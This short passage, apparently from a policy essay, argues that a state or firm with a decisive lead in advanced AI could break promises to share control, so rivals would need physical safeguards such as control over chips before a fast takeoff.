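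Governments have promised less. Neither the talks that the United States and China agreed to hold nor the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits anyone to sharing control of the most capable systems.

Like the rising state in Powell's argument, a leader with a decisive advantage might break even a sincere promise. A promise binds the leader only while others can punish it for breaking its word, and if its advantage is large enough, no one can. Rivals would therefore need to secure physical safeguards before takeoff that the leader couldn't easily replace or disable later, such as control over some of its chips. If takeoff were fast, they would have little time to do this once it had begun.
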